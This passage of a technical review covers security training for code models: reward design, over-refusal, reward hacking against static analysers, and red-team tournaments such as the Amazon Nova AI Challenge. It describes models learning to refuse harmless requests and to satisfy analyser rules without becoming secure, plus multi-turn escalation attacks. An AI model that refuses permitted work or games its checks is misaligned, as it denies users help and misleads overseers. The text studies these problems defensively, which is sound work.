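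The guidelines forbid insecure code even as a demonstration, so a lecturer who wants a vulnerable function for a class should get only a description of one. The model is also supposed to refuse immediately if the user's own code contains a flaw, which would rule out many ordinary requests for help. The finished model doesn't always follow this rule. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to improve a network server that accepts data without checking it, and the model identifies the problem and suggests fixes instead of refusing.

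Liu and colleagues say that reinforcement learning didn't work without the first stage, because the untrained model couldn't produce good enough safety reasoning. They give no figures for that preliminary experiment.

The hints may be a weakness. *SecPI* compared prompts for generating reasoning to train on. An untrained model wrote its most secure code when the prompt named the relevant CWEs, but training on the resulting reasoning worked much worse than training on reasoning from a prompt that asked the model to find the CWEs itself. When given the CWEs, the model treated them as part of the task and skipped the analysis, so the reasoning didn't teach it how to find them. Reinforcement learning afterwards might have made up for the difference, but the experiment didn't include it.

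### Scoring answers in groups

The second stage uses 78,000 hard coding prompts, 8,000 malicious requests, 46,000 ordinary coding tasks and 11,000 security questions. An answer to a hard coding prompt earns 1 if it contains code and CodeGuru finds no flaw, 0.8 if it is a refusal without code, and 0 if the code is insecure.

To turn these rewards into updates, Liu and colleagues use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that researchers at DeepSeek developed for mathematical reasoning. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's reward R<sub>i</sub> with the others:

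$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_n)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_n)}$$

The result is called the advantage. Suppose the model writes eight answers to the request for a review page: two secure programs, one refusal and five insecure programs. Their rewards total 2.8, so the mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation is about 0.46.

| Answers | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|
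| 2 secure programs | 1 | +1.43 |
| 1 refusal | 0.8 | +0.99 |
| 5 insecure programs | 0 | −0.77 |

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. In its basic form, GRPO maximizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\Big),$$

where ρ<sub>i,t</sub> is the current probability of token t in answer y<sub>i</sub>, divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clipping keeps each update small. If ε is 0.2, the model gains nothing from making a token in a secure answer more than 20% likelier than it was.

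The oracle's errors directly affect the advantages. If CodeGuru misses the flaw in one of the five insecure programs, that program also earns a reward of 1. The mean reward rises to about 0.48, and the flawed program gets an advantage of +1.10, the same as the two secure ones.

### Why a refusal earns almost as much as a solution

Liu and colleagues give two reasons for the 0.8. A model needs to refuse malicious coding tasks, and refusing is better than writing vulnerable code. Some of their hard prompts also require an insecure method, so no secure program can satisfy them.

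But the same reward applies to honest requests. If the model writes secure code on 60% of its attempts at a prompt, attempting it earns 0.6 on average, while refusing earns 0.8. On these prompts alone, refusing earns a higher average reward when the model succeeds less than 80% of the time.

GRPO can favor refusals even more because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a group contains one refusal and seven insecure programs, the refusal's advantage is +2.65. A single secure program among seven insecure ones would get the same advantage, so the difference between the reward for a refusal (0.8) and for a secure program (1) disappears. That difference matters only when a group contains both refusals and secure programs. With one refusal and seven secure programs, the refusal's advantage is −2.65. In a group of eight with a single refusal, training discourages the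 refusal only if at least six of the other answers are secure.

The other tasks counter this because a refusal earns 0 on them. It fails the tests on an ordinary coding task, and the judging model marks it as a failure on a security question. These two kinds of task make up 57,000 of the 143,000 prompts, or about 40%. From them the model learns that refusing often earns nothing, but it could still learn to refuse only requests that resemble the hard prompts. To detect that, Liu and colleagues built XSCode, a set of 589 harmless coding requests that sound dangerous.

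A lower reward for refusals might also help. If refusing earned 0.3 instead of 0.8, attempting a prompt would have a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the model succeeds more than 30% of the time. The paper doesn't compare different values.

### Prompts that give no signal

If all eight answers to a prompt earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model therefore learns nothing from a prompt that it always solves, never solves, or always refuses, since every refusal earns 0.8. Once the model refuses an honest request every time, only training on other prompts can correct it.

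Sijwali and Saha tested partial credit, which is one way to get a signal from prompts that the model never solves. Liu and colleagues instead adjust how many prompts they fetch. If they want n useful prompts and a fraction l of the last batch was useful, they fetch n/l for the next one. For example, if they want 128 useful prompts and 40% of the last batch was useful, they fetch 128/0.4 = 320. If half of those are useful, the update uses all 160.

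DAPO, an earlier method, fetches batches until it has enough useful prompts and discards the surplus. If 40% of prompts were useful, a batch of 128 would yield about 51 useful ones, so DAPO would need three batches to collect 128 and would discard about 26. Fetching each batch also restarts the generation and checking software. In a test with the 14-billion-parameter model, DAPO's sampler took 694 seconds per update and discarded 15% of the useful prompts, while the new sampler took 611 seconds.

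The model trained with the new sampler also scored higher on seven of eight tests, by 1 to 4 percentage points. The paper reports only one training run with each sampler, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### A controlled comparison of training methods

To compare methods fairly, Liu and colleagues applied four kinds of training to the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. SafeCoder trains the model on past security fixes, and Xu and colleagues' method trains it on preference pairs. The other two columns show the PurpCode model after each stage. The security tests count secure answers, and the over-refusal tests count harmless requests that the model answers. XSCode also requires the code to be secure.

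| Test | What checks the answer | Before training | SafeCoder | Xu and colleagues | Rule learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Security** | | | | | | |
| CyberSecEval coding tasks | CodeGuru | 64.9% | 74.4% | 75.5% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| University red-team prompts | CodeGuru | 47.9% | 67.9% | 58.0% | 59.1% | 79.3% |
| CodeLMSec | CodeQL | 39.6% | 97.9% | 52.1% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
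| CWEval, Python | Tests and CodeQL | 48.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| **Over-refusal** | | | | | | |
| CyberSecEval harmless requests | Judging model | 90.1% | 26.3% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 97.9% |
| XSCode | Refusal check and CodeGuru | 83.9% | 51.1% | 96.3% | 84.7% | 97.3% |
| XSTest | Judging model | 86.8% | 23.2% | 87.2% | 93.4% | 96.8% |
| **Utility** | | | | | | |
| HumanEval+ | Tests | 79.9% | 48.8% | 82.3% | 81.1% | 82.4% |
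| MBPP+ | Tests | 68.5% | 59.0% | 70.9% | 64.0% | 66.4% |

Reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement in security. It added 20 points on the red-team prompts and 44 on CodeLMSec, compared with 11 and 15 from rule learning. It also reduced over-refusal, which suggests that the ordinary tasks and security questions helped prevent it, though no experiment removed them to confirm this.

The gain on CWEval, the only security test here that also requires working code, was only four points, all from rule learning. Xu and colleagues' method reached 56.0%, which probably amounts to one more task passed. The small gain isn't surprising, because the reward for a hard coding prompt doesn't depend on whether the program does what the user asked. A short, secure program that ignores half of the request gets the full reward of 1.

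Testing security alone can be misleading. SafeCoder scored 97.9% on CodeLMSec, almost as high as the final PurpCode model, but only 20.0% on CWEval. It also answered only 26.3% of CyberSecEval's harmless security requests. Liu and colleagues conclude that its security depends largely on over-refusal.

There may be other reasons for SafeCoder's low scores. The judging model counts irrelevant answers as failures along with refusals, so a model that training has damaged will score badly even when it doesn't refuse. Every model also received a system prompt that told it to check each request for safety, which may have encouraged refusals. The damage also varies between studies. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Wu and colleagues found that SafeCoder cut the HumanEval+ score from 79.9% to 62.1%. Quan and colleagues found almost no loss for the same model on the Python part of CWEval, where its score fell from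 45.0% to 43.5%.

PurpCode clearly outperforms Xu and colleagues' simpler method on CodeLMSec and the red-team prompts, but the two are within about a point of each other on CyberSecEval's coding tasks, XSCode and HumanEval+. Xu and colleagues' model also assisted with more cyberattacks, giving safe responses to 82.5% of the malicious requests in another part of CyberSecEval, compared with 96.2% for PurpCode and 99.1% before training. Their method doesn't train on malicious requests, so a developer who used it would need to train the model for safety separately.

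### The 32-billion-parameter model

Liu and colleagues also compared their larger model with commercial ones from mid-2025, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4:

| Test | Before training | Rule learning | Reinforcement learning | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval coding tasks | 64.8% | 68.5% | 80.8% | 67.9% |
| University red-team prompts | 45.8% | 63.2% | 77.6% | 57.3% |
| CodeLMSec | 29.2% | 71.4% | 94.8% | 64.1% |
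| CWEval, Python | 40.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | Not reported |
| CyberSecEval harmless requests | 84.4% | 62.5% | 92.7% | 96.1% |
| XSCode | 86.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 84.7% |
| HumanEval+ | 83.5% | 81.1% | 83.5% | Not reported |

The red-team prompts come from 1,000 conversations in which university teams attacked an 8-billion-parameter PurpCode model during an Amazon competition. This should put PurpCode at a disadvantage, since the teams were looking for its weaknesses and not Claude's. However, CodeGuru scored the answers for security, and only PurpCode had trained against it. For example, CodeGuru flags a file that might stay open after an error, and the rule-learning guidelines tell the model to prevent this. Some of the 20-point lead may come from satisfying such rules. The lead on CodeLMSec is more convincing, because CodeQL scored those answers. But neither test checks whether the code works,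 and the comparison with commercial models leaves out CWEval.

Rule learning made over-refusal much worse in this model. The share of harmless security requests the model answered fell from 84.4% to 62.5%, then rose to 92.7% after reinforcement learning. In the smaller model, rule learning had slightly improved this score. A developer who stopped after rule learning could therefore end up with a far less helpful model, and testing a smaller version might not reveal the problem.

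The training focused on Python, but scores on CyberSecEval's coding tasks rose in all eight programming languages. Python went from 74.6% to 94.3%, Java from 48.5% to 83.0% and C from 56.4% to 66.1%. These results call for some caution because the paper describes only CodeGuru's Python rules and doesn't explain how code in languages such as C and Rust was scored.

On malicious requests, the model resisted most single-message attacks about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 did. It was weaker against ActorAttack, which leads up to a harmful request over several messages, resisting 87.8% of those attacks compared with Claude's 95.1%. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because their reinforcement learning used only single-message prompts. They had generated 6,500 multi-message prompts but left them out of that stage.

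### Rewarding individual tokens

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Consider a secure version of the earlier `find_user` function:

```python
def find_user(db, username):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (username,)).fetchone()
```

The question mark and the separate `(username,)` prevent SQL injection, but GRPO rewards the variable name `query` just as much. Over many answers, the rewards for irrelevant tokens tend to average out because those tokens appear in insecure programs too. This takes many samples, especially when a flaw depends on a single character.

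Quan and colleagues tried to make the reward more precise in a method called SRCode. A teacher model reads each program, marks the tokens that implement a security measure and decides whether the program contains a flaw. Token t<sub>j</sub> in a program of L tokens then receives

$$r_j=r^{\mathrm{orig}}_j+\alpha\,\mathbf{1}[t_j\in T]+\frac{r_{\mathrm{global}}}{L}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the program has a flaw}].$$

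The first term comes from an ordinary reward model, and each **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. T is the set of marked tokens, α is a fixed bonus, and r<sub>global</sub> is a negative number that depends on the number and severity of the flaws.

The bonus goes only to specific tokens, while the penalty is spread evenly over the whole function. Suppose a 60-token function makes a secure database query but also writes a password to a log. With α = 0.1 and r<sub>global</sub> = −1.2, the eight tokens that secure the query each receive 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08 from the last two terms. All the others receive −0.02, so the tokens that leak the password are penalized no more than the function's name. The bonuses can also cancel out the penalty, as they would here with 12 marked tokens instead of eight. Unless something limits the total bonus, a model could learn to fill its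 programs with unnecessary checks.

SRCode uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO. PPO trains a second network, V, to predict the future reward at each point in an answer. The advantage of a token depends on how much better things went than predicted:

$$\delta_j=r_j+\gamma V(s_{j+1})-V(s_j),\qquad \hat{A}_j=\sum_{l\geq 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{j+l}$$

Here s<sub>j</sub> is the prompt and the code so far, and γ and λ are constants between 0 and 1. Earlier tokens share the credit for a later bonus. If γλ is 0.95, a token ten places before the question mark gets about 60% as much credit for the bonus as the question mark does. This makes sense for code, because the model may have committed to a secure query several tokens earlier. The disadvantage is the extra network, which GRPO doesn't need.

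Quan and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to detect and repair flaws, then applied reinforcement learning to writing secure code. They tested the parts of the method separately:

| Training | CWEval, C and C++ | CodeLMSec | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 75.9% | 61.9% |
| Supervised only | 32.7% | 85.9% | 68.8% |
| Ordinary PPO only | 26.9% | 84.5% | 65.8% |
| Supervised, then ordinary PPO | 30.8% | 83.9% | 66.8% |
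| PPO with token rewards only | 34.6% | 86.7% | 67.3% |
| Supervised, then PPO with token rewards | 38.5% | 88.7% | 74.8% |

Ordinary PPO made the supervised model slightly worse on all three tests, while PPO with token rewards made it better, so reinforcement learning doesn't automatically improve on supervised training, and the design of the reward matters. But the CWEval scores are consistent with a test of about 52 tasks. If so, the full method solved only three more tasks than supervised training alone, and ordinary PPO solved one fewer.

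The full method also raised the score on the Python part of CWEval from 45.0% to 54.2%, slightly above the 52.0% that Quan and colleagues measured for PurpCode's 14-billion-parameter model. Since the two methods started from different models, the comparison doesn't show that token rewards work better than GRPO. The method also depends on the teacher model's judgement, and most of the evaluation covers C and C++.

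### Rewards that stop matching security

In reward over-optimization, a model can keep earning more reward while its code gets worse. Le and colleagues saw this when they trained two Qwen2.5-Coder models with GRPO and six different security rewards. One reward came from a static analyser and another from a process reward model, a learned model that scores code security. When either was the only security check for the 3-billion-parameter model, the training reward kept rising, but the share of held-out tasks with secure, working code eventually fell.

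Averaging either score with the results of real attacks, from the FALCON system, worked much better. The earlier program that avoids an analyser's rule by running a command through `["sh", "-c", cmd]` earns the full security score from the analyser alone, but the average drops to half if an attack on the running program succeeds. On the held-out tasks, the two combinations with FALCON reached 57.3% and 52.0% with the smaller model, and 70.9% and 77.3% with the 7-billion-parameter model. For the larger model, both combinations did better than the 68.7% from FALCON alone, so both scores added useful information to the attack results.

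### Supervised training as an alternative

*SecPI* gives some reason to doubt Liu and colleagues' argument that supervised training needs expensive, high-quality answers and copes poorly with unfamiliar situations. It trains models that already reason before answering, using 1,327 ordinary programming problems in which a security flaw could arise. DeepSeek-R1 wrote one answer to each problem, with detailed security reasoning, and the models learned to reproduce both without being asked to think about security. Creating the data and training a 32-billion-parameter model cost less than 100 US dollars.

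The training raised QwQ 32B's share of secure, working answers on CWEval from 48.2% to 62.2%. After training only on injection flaws, the model also improved by about 9 points on memory-safety tasks. On BaxBench, where the model must write a complete server application, the gain was smaller, from 18.4% to 22.0%. The models' scores on ordinary programming problems changed by between −6.8% and +2%.

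In the same tests, PurpCode's 32-billion-parameter model scored 30.9% on CWEval. Liu and colleagues reported 48.0%, but they used only the Python tasks. The comparison also comes from the developers of a rival method, and the starting models were very different. QwQ 32B already scored 48.2% before any security training, so more than half of its final lead over PurpCode existed from the start.

The next table gives each method's results on CWEval. The scores come from different models and different parts of the benchmark, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they show how much each method improved its own starting model.

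| Method | Starting model | What supplies the security signal | Secure, working answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | CodeGuru | 48.0% to 52.0% (Python) |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Learned reward model | 32.9% to 34.3% (with partial credit for function) |
| Quan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Teacher model that marks tokens | 28.9% to 38.5% (C and C++) |
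| *SecPI* | QwQ 32B | Teacher model's written reasoning | 48.2% to 62.2% |

The largest gain came from the only method without reinforcement learning. A strong reasoning model may have more unused security knowledge for training to bring out. A developer who starts with such a model could try supervised training first, since it takes less compute, then use reinforcement learning on the prompts that still cause failures. *SecPI* didn't check its training answers with an oracle, so filtering out the insecure ones would be an easy improvement to test before adding reinforcement learning.

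## Repeating the attack on each new version of the model

Prompts that a developer collects before training become less useful as training proceeds. When a model writes insecure code on 60% of its attempts at a prompt, a group of eight answers has a 98% chance of containing both secure and insecure ones to compare. Once training has cut the failure rate to 5%, that chance falls to 34%.

Meanwhile, the model still fails on other kinds of prompts. For example, it may now write a secure `find_user` query even when a comment claims that the username has already been checked, but still copy an insecure query from an old function in the same file. If none of the collected prompts contains such a function, the developer has to attack the trained model again to find the problem.

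### One round, step by step

A round starts with the current model and ends with a new version:

1. **Attack.** Run the attacker on the current model and sample several answers to each prompt.
2. **Check.** Run the oracle on the answers, then recheck the failing prompts on fresh answers to remove those that failed by chance.
3. **Remove duplicates.** Group the prompts that provoke the same mistake in the same way, and keep a few from each group.
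4. **Repair.** Produce a secure answer to each prompt, and confirm that it passes both the oracle and any functional tests.
5. **Mix.** Combine the new examples with examples from every earlier round and with utility data.
6. **Train.** Train on the mixture to get the next version.
7. **Re-test.** Test the new version on the prompts from all rounds, on a new attack, on a held-out attacker and on ordinary tasks.

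Training can continue from the latest version or start again from the original model. Starting again avoids building on any damage from earlier rounds, but it takes more computation. If each of ten rounds adds 1,000 examples and the developer retrains on all the examples so far each time, the model processes 55,000 examples, compared with 10,000 if it only trains on the new ones. A compromise is to continue from the latest version and replay a sample of the old examples.

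### An example with three rounds

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer is hardening a model that writes database functions. The training attacker rewrites single requests by adding false comments, old code or misleading variable names. The held-out attacker uses a conversation instead, first asking for a secure function and then requesting a change that is hard to make safely, such as letting the user choose which column to sort by.

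| Test | Original model | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures on round 1 prompts | 60% | 12% | 15% | 21% |
| Failures on round 2 prompts | – | 45% | 10% | 12% |
| Failures on round 3 prompts | – | – | 30% | 8% |
| Failures against the held-out attacker | 40% | 39% | 37% | 36% |
| Ordinary tasks solved | 70% | 70% | 69% | 69% |

The training attacker seems to be running out of new attacks that work. Its new prompts caused failures 60% of the time in the first round, 45% in the second and 30% in the third, and each round of training brought the rate down to about 10%. But the held-out attacker still succeeds almost as often as it did at the start, because the model has learned to handle misleading requests but not difficult changes.

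The first row shows forgetting. After round 1, the model failed on 12% of the round 1 prompts, but two rounds later it fails on 21%. With R<sub>i,j</sub> for the failure rate of the model after round i on the prompts from round j, the average amount forgotten by round k is

$$F_k=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j<k}\Big(R_{k,j}-\min_{j\leq i<k}R_{i,j}\Big).$$

After round 3, the model has lost 9 points on the first set and 2 on the second, so F<sub>3</sub> is 5.5 points. If each rate comes from 200 independent answers, the 9-point loss is about 2.4 standard errors and is probably real. The held-out attacker's 4-point decline is less than one standard error and could be due to chance.

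### When to stop

The projects described below ran for a fixed number of rounds or until a competition ended. A developer could instead set rules before starting:

- If the score on ordinary tasks falls below a chosen minimum, discard the new version and return to the previous one.
- If forgetting exceeds the sampling error, repeat the round with more old examples before attacking again.
- If the held-out attacker's success rate hasn't clearly fallen for two rounds, stop using the current training attacker and build a different one.
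- If several different attackers all find few new failures, stop training.

Under the third rule, the developer in the example would have replaced the training attacker after round 2. If a held-out attacker's results influence these decisions, that attacker is no longer fully independent, so the final evaluation needs a different held-out attacker.

### Outside attackers in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge

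A developer who builds both the attacker and the defender may overlook the same weaknesses in both. The Amazon Nova AI Challenge of 2024–2025 avoided this by having universities attack each other's models. Five red teams built automated attackers, and five other teams built coding assistants from the same 8-billion-parameter model (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, 2025).

Three tournaments preceded the finals. In each, every attacker held 200 scored conversations with every defender, for a total of 5,000, and could send up to five prompts per conversation. An attack succeeded if the analyser CodeGuru found a flaw of at least medium severity in the defender's Python code, or if an expert panel decided the defender had helped with a malicious request. From the second tournament onwards, each match-up began with 200 unscored conversations in which the attacker could probe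 for weaknesses. Teams couldn't retrain their models between probing and scoring, but an attacker could adapt automatically.

To discourage refusals, the organisers multiplied each defender's success rate by the fourth power of its utility score. In the first tournament, one defender resisted 87.1% of attacks but scored only 74.7% for utility, so its final score was 27.1.

Between tournaments, defenders trained on the attacks that had beaten them. Adding up the published results gives these totals:

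| | Tournament 1 | Tournament 2 | Tournament 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average defence success rate | 68.8% | 67.3% | 73.2% |
| Conversations with insecure code | 967 | 1,378 | 1,039 |
| Conversations with help for a malicious request | 587 | 237 | 178 |

Sahai and colleagues conclude that the defenders became "consistently safer with each tournament". That is clearly true for malicious requests, but attackers obtained insecure code slightly more often in the third tournament than in the first. The attackers also improved and increasingly concentrated on insecure code, so this increase doesn't show that the defenders got worse. The organisers could have separated the two effects by running the first tournament's attackers against the third tournament's defenders.

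The third tournament also shows how much a result can depend on the choice of attacker. The second-ranked defender lost 65.5% of its conversations with one attacker and 18% with another, but at most 1% with each of the other three. If only those three had taken part, it would have looked almost perfectly secure.

Team rankings changed a lot between tournaments. Sahai and colleagues think this happened because defenders trained on the most successful attacks, which then stopped working. This gives attackers a reason to save their best methods for the end. The organisers suggested holding tournaments more often. The second edition keeps the format of five teams on each side, according to Amazon's *Call for Proposals*. Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* describes a schedule of six more rounds from March to August, followed by a final in September.

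### How Hokie Tokie rebuilt its training data

The Virginia Tech team, Hokie Tokie, rebuilt its training data for each tournament. *Data is All You Need (Almost)* (Zeng, Dabas and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of the team's model.

To attack the first version of the model, the team generated prompts from CodeGuru's list of flaws and from a MITRE catalogue of attack techniques. It then collected the model's failures and repaired them. CodeGuru identified the flawed lines and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote only those lines, repeating both steps until CodeGuru found no flaws. The team trained the second version on the original data and the repaired failures.

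Before the third tournament, the team tried to learn from the attackers' methods as well as from individual attacks. Claude read each conversation in which the model had written insecure code and named three "skills" that the attacker had used. The team sorted the 983 skills into seven groups, such as incremental escalation and context fragmentation. For each failed conversation, Claude then wrote three new ones with secure answers throughout, each combining a skill from the original with two from other groups. The team also ran automated attackers against its model, including one that started with a harmless request and escalated over up to five turns.

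The final dataset had about 45,000 examples for avoiding insecure code, 17,000 for refusing malicious requests and 55,000 for general usefulness. Only 889 were direct repairs of failures, so the team relied mostly on generated variations. To limit repetition, it rejected a new prompt if its average similarity to existing prompts in the same category was 0.7 or more. This is a weak safeguard, because an exact copy of one prompt can pass if it differs enough from the rest of the category.

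The table shows how often each version wrote insecure code in four of the tests, followed by two measures of usefulness:

| Test | Original model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Insecure code** | | | | |
| Plain requests | 27.8% | 14.4% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| Single prompts based on attack skills | 50.7% | 6.4% | 55.9% | 19.1% |
| Conversations with an automated agent | 56.4% | 37.0% | 42.3% | 16.7% |
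| Conversations that had caused earlier failures | 42.2% | 46.6% | 57.8% | 22.2% |
| **Usefulness** | | | | |
| Harmless requests answered after a hostile conversation | 98.3% | 71.1% | 59.3% | 96.6% |
| HumanEval problems solved | – | 94.0% | 87.8% | 73.8% |

Every version improved on plain requests. But version 2 did worse than version 1 on the other three security tests, and worse than even the original model on the skill-based prompts. A developer who tested only plain requests would have missed these regressions.

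The result looks like forgetting, even though version 2's training data still included everything from version 1, but it could have other causes. The harder tests drew on conversations from the second tournament and later practice rounds, so they probably over-represent attacks that worked on version 2. Version 1's 6.4% is also suspiciously low, since the same model failed on 14.4% of plain requests. It may have refused many of the skill-based prompts or answered them without code.

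Version 3 did much better, but Zeng and colleagues had also changed the system's design. One copy of the model, trained mainly to refuse malicious requests, now read each prompt first. If the first 100 tokens of its answer contained a word such as "sorry" or "cannot", the system returned a standard refusal. Otherwise, a second copy, trained mainly to write secure code, answered the prompt. These refusals may account for some of the improvement. The filter could also have contributed to the fall in the HumanEval score, because a harmless answer that begins "This function cannot take an empty list" would trigger a refusal.

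The training data and the harder tests came from the same generators, so the tests don't measure how version 3 would handle an unfamiliar attacker. A comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests the gains were partly specific to the competition. Claude wrote insecure code on 36.0% of the skill-based prompts, almost twice version 3's rate, but on only 2.2% of the plain requests, about a third of version 3's rate.

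The team reports that it finished second in the first tournament and first in the second. However, AI Center FEE CTU's *Team AlquistCoder advances to the finals of Amazon Nova AI Challenge* doesn't list it among the four defenders in the finals. The published leaderboards are anonymous, so they don't show why it is missing. According to the ACTION Institute, the winning defender was PurpCorn-PLAN, the team that developed PurpCode.

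### Training another model on the competition's conversations

The competition also produced training data that other developers could use. In *Adversarial Arena*, Goyal, Sahai and colleagues (2026) collected 19,683 labelled conversations from the official tournaments and used them to train Mistral-7B-Instruct, an older open model that hadn't taken part.

They trained one version on 9,942 conversations in which CodeGuru had found no insecure code, and a separate version on 13,336 conversations in which the defender had not helped with a malicious request.

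| Test | Before training | After training | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval-Instruct (secure code) | 72.60% | 86.01% | +13.41 | +18.47% |
| CyberSecEval-MITRE (malicious requests refused) | 57.10% | 73.90% | +16.80 | +29.42% |

The paper's headline gains of 18.47% and 29.42% are therefore relative to the untrained Mistral model. Only the 18.47% gain concerns secure code. It corresponds to a drop of about half in the share of insecure answers, from 27.4% to 14.0%.

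Neither test measures whether the model remained useful. The first training set can include conversations in which the defender refused every request, which would teach the model to refuse. The experiment also doesn't compare the results with those from the same number of conversations from a single team or tournament, so it can't show how much the repeated competition contributed.

The paper offers indirect evidence that new rounds and new attackers add variety. Goyal and colleagues converted the conversations into vectors and measured the distances between them. The average distance was 0.302 within a tournament and 0.327 between tournaments. It was 0.290 between conversations by the same attacking team and 0.321 between those by different teams. These differences are small, but they suggest adding another attacker increases variety at least as much as adding another round.

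### Playing against the previous version

A developer without outside attackers can use the model's previous version as the opponent. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Your Mistakes*, call their approach Tree-like Self-Play. It starts from secure programs in which a language model has marked the points where a programmer could easily introduce a flaw. In the earlier `find_user` function, one such point comes just after `query =`:

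| | Code after `query =` |
|---|---|
| Secure reference program | `"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?"` |
| Possible continuation by the previous version | `f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{username}'"` |

The previous version receives the request and the secure code up to the marked point, then writes the rest of the program. The new version learns to prefer the reference program over that continuation. After training, the new version becomes the opponent for the next iteration.

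With x for the request, c for the code before the marked point, s for the secure continuation and u for the opponent's, the loss for one comparison is

$$\ell=\log(1+e^{-z}),\qquad z=\lambda\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(s\mid x,c)}{p_{\theta_t}(s\mid x,c)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(u\mid x,c)}{p_{\theta_t}(u\mid x,c)}\right].$$

Here p<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training, p<sub>θ<sub>t</sub></sub> is the previous version, and λ controls the strength of the preference. The shared code c cancels out, so the loss depends only on what follows the marked point. At the start of an iteration, the two versions are identical, so z is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If λ is 1 and training doubles the probability of s and halves that of u, the loss falls to 0.22. This is the DPO loss with the previous version in place of a permanently frozen starting model.

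The method repeats only part of the attack. The opponent writes new code in each iteration, but the requests and marked points stay the same, so the model is never trained on a new kind of prompt. The published algorithm also doesn't check that the opponent's continuation is insecure. As the opponent improves, more of its continuations will be secure, and training will penalize that secure code just because it differs from the reference. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the opponent's examples become less challenging as the model improves.

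They tested CodeLlama-7B on SecurityEval, a set of 121 Python tasks, and on C and C++ tasks involving CWEs that were absent from training:

| Training | Secure Python answers | Flaws found for unseen CWEs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 64 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on secure code | 57.0% | 50 |
| Self-play without marked points | 69.6% | 42 |
| SafeCoder | 73.7% | – |
| Tree-like Self-Play | 75.8% | 34 |

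The Python score rose from 55.0% for the untrained model to 75.8% after training. The paper gives the starting score as 57.0%, but that figure belongs to a different training method. The lead over SafeCoder is only about two or three tasks. Marking the risky points seems to matter more, since it added 6.2 points to ordinary self-play. General coding ability hardly changed, as the share of HumanEval problems solved on the first attempt went from 34.5% to 34.0%.

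The paper gives two figures for the reduction in flaws on unseen CWEs. The first, 32%, matches the fall from 50 flaws to 34, so it is also relative to ordinary fine-tuning. The second, 24.5%, appears in the abstract and is close to the average reduction for the study's three models relative to their untrained versions. Those reductions were 47% for CodeLlama but only 13% and 14% for the two Qwen models.

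Chen and colleagues also report that models trained only on C and C++ wrote more secure code in Python, JavaScript, Go and Ruby. Across these four languages, flaws fell from 106 to 57 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 93 to 41 for the 3B version. For CodeLlama, however, the paper gives the same counts as for C and C++, 115 before training and 94 after. An exact match is unlikely, so one set of results may have been copied by mistake.

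The paper reports results only for the final models, not for each iteration, so it doesn't establish whether repeating the process helped. Most of the gain could have come from the first iteration.

The method worked best when the mistake and its consequence were close together. Compared with self-play without marked points, it reduced cross-site scripting flaws from 36 to 16 and unchecked return values from 12 to 0. But it increased use-after-free errors from 3 to 7 and null-pointer errors from 7 to 14. In such cases, the unsafe decision may come many lines before the crash, and a single marked point may not link the two.

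### Repeated tricks and false alarms

An attacker can keep succeeding without finding anything new. The Nova organisers tried to prevent this by reducing an attacker's score if its successful conversations were too similar. They measured similarity with BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words. In the third tournament, this penalty reduced one attacker's score against one defender from 19.0 to 11.4. But most diversity scores were above 90 out of 100, so the penalty was usually small.

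Like min-hash, BLEU compares only wording, so it can miss a repeated trick, such as differently worded requests that all lead the model to write code that leaves a file open. In the third tournament, unclosed resources and command injection made up 57% of the findings in the ten most common categories. Counting failures by type of mistake would reveal such repetition better than comparing prompts.

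Another option is to reward attackers for balanced success across goals. Goyal and colleagues suggest using the harmonic mean of an attacker's success rates. An attacker that succeeds 40% of the time at eliciting insecure code but only 2% of the time with malicious requests has an ordinary average of 21% and a harmonic mean of 3.8%. The same calculation could cover several groups of CWEs.

Repeated rounds can also overfit the model to the tool that judges its code. Zeng and colleagues used CodeGuru to choose the types of flaw, repair the code and grade the results, and the competition used it for scoring. A flaw that CodeGuru can't detect could survive every round without affecting any of these numbers. In the finals, eight experts working in pairs also attacked the defenders by hand, which provided a partial check.

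False alarms make up a larger share of alerts as the model improves. For example, the earlier analyser misses 40% of flaws and wrongly flags 5% of sound programs. When 60% of programs are flawed, only about 5% of its alerts are false. Once training has cut the share of flawed programs to 5%, about 61% of its alerts are false. The attacker then mostly collects prompts on which the analyser is wrong, and further training teaches the model to avoid harmless code. Developers can detect this by reviewing a sample of each round's new failures or testing them with exploits. If most are false alarms, developers need to improve the oracle before another round can help.

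## Training the attacker and the defender together

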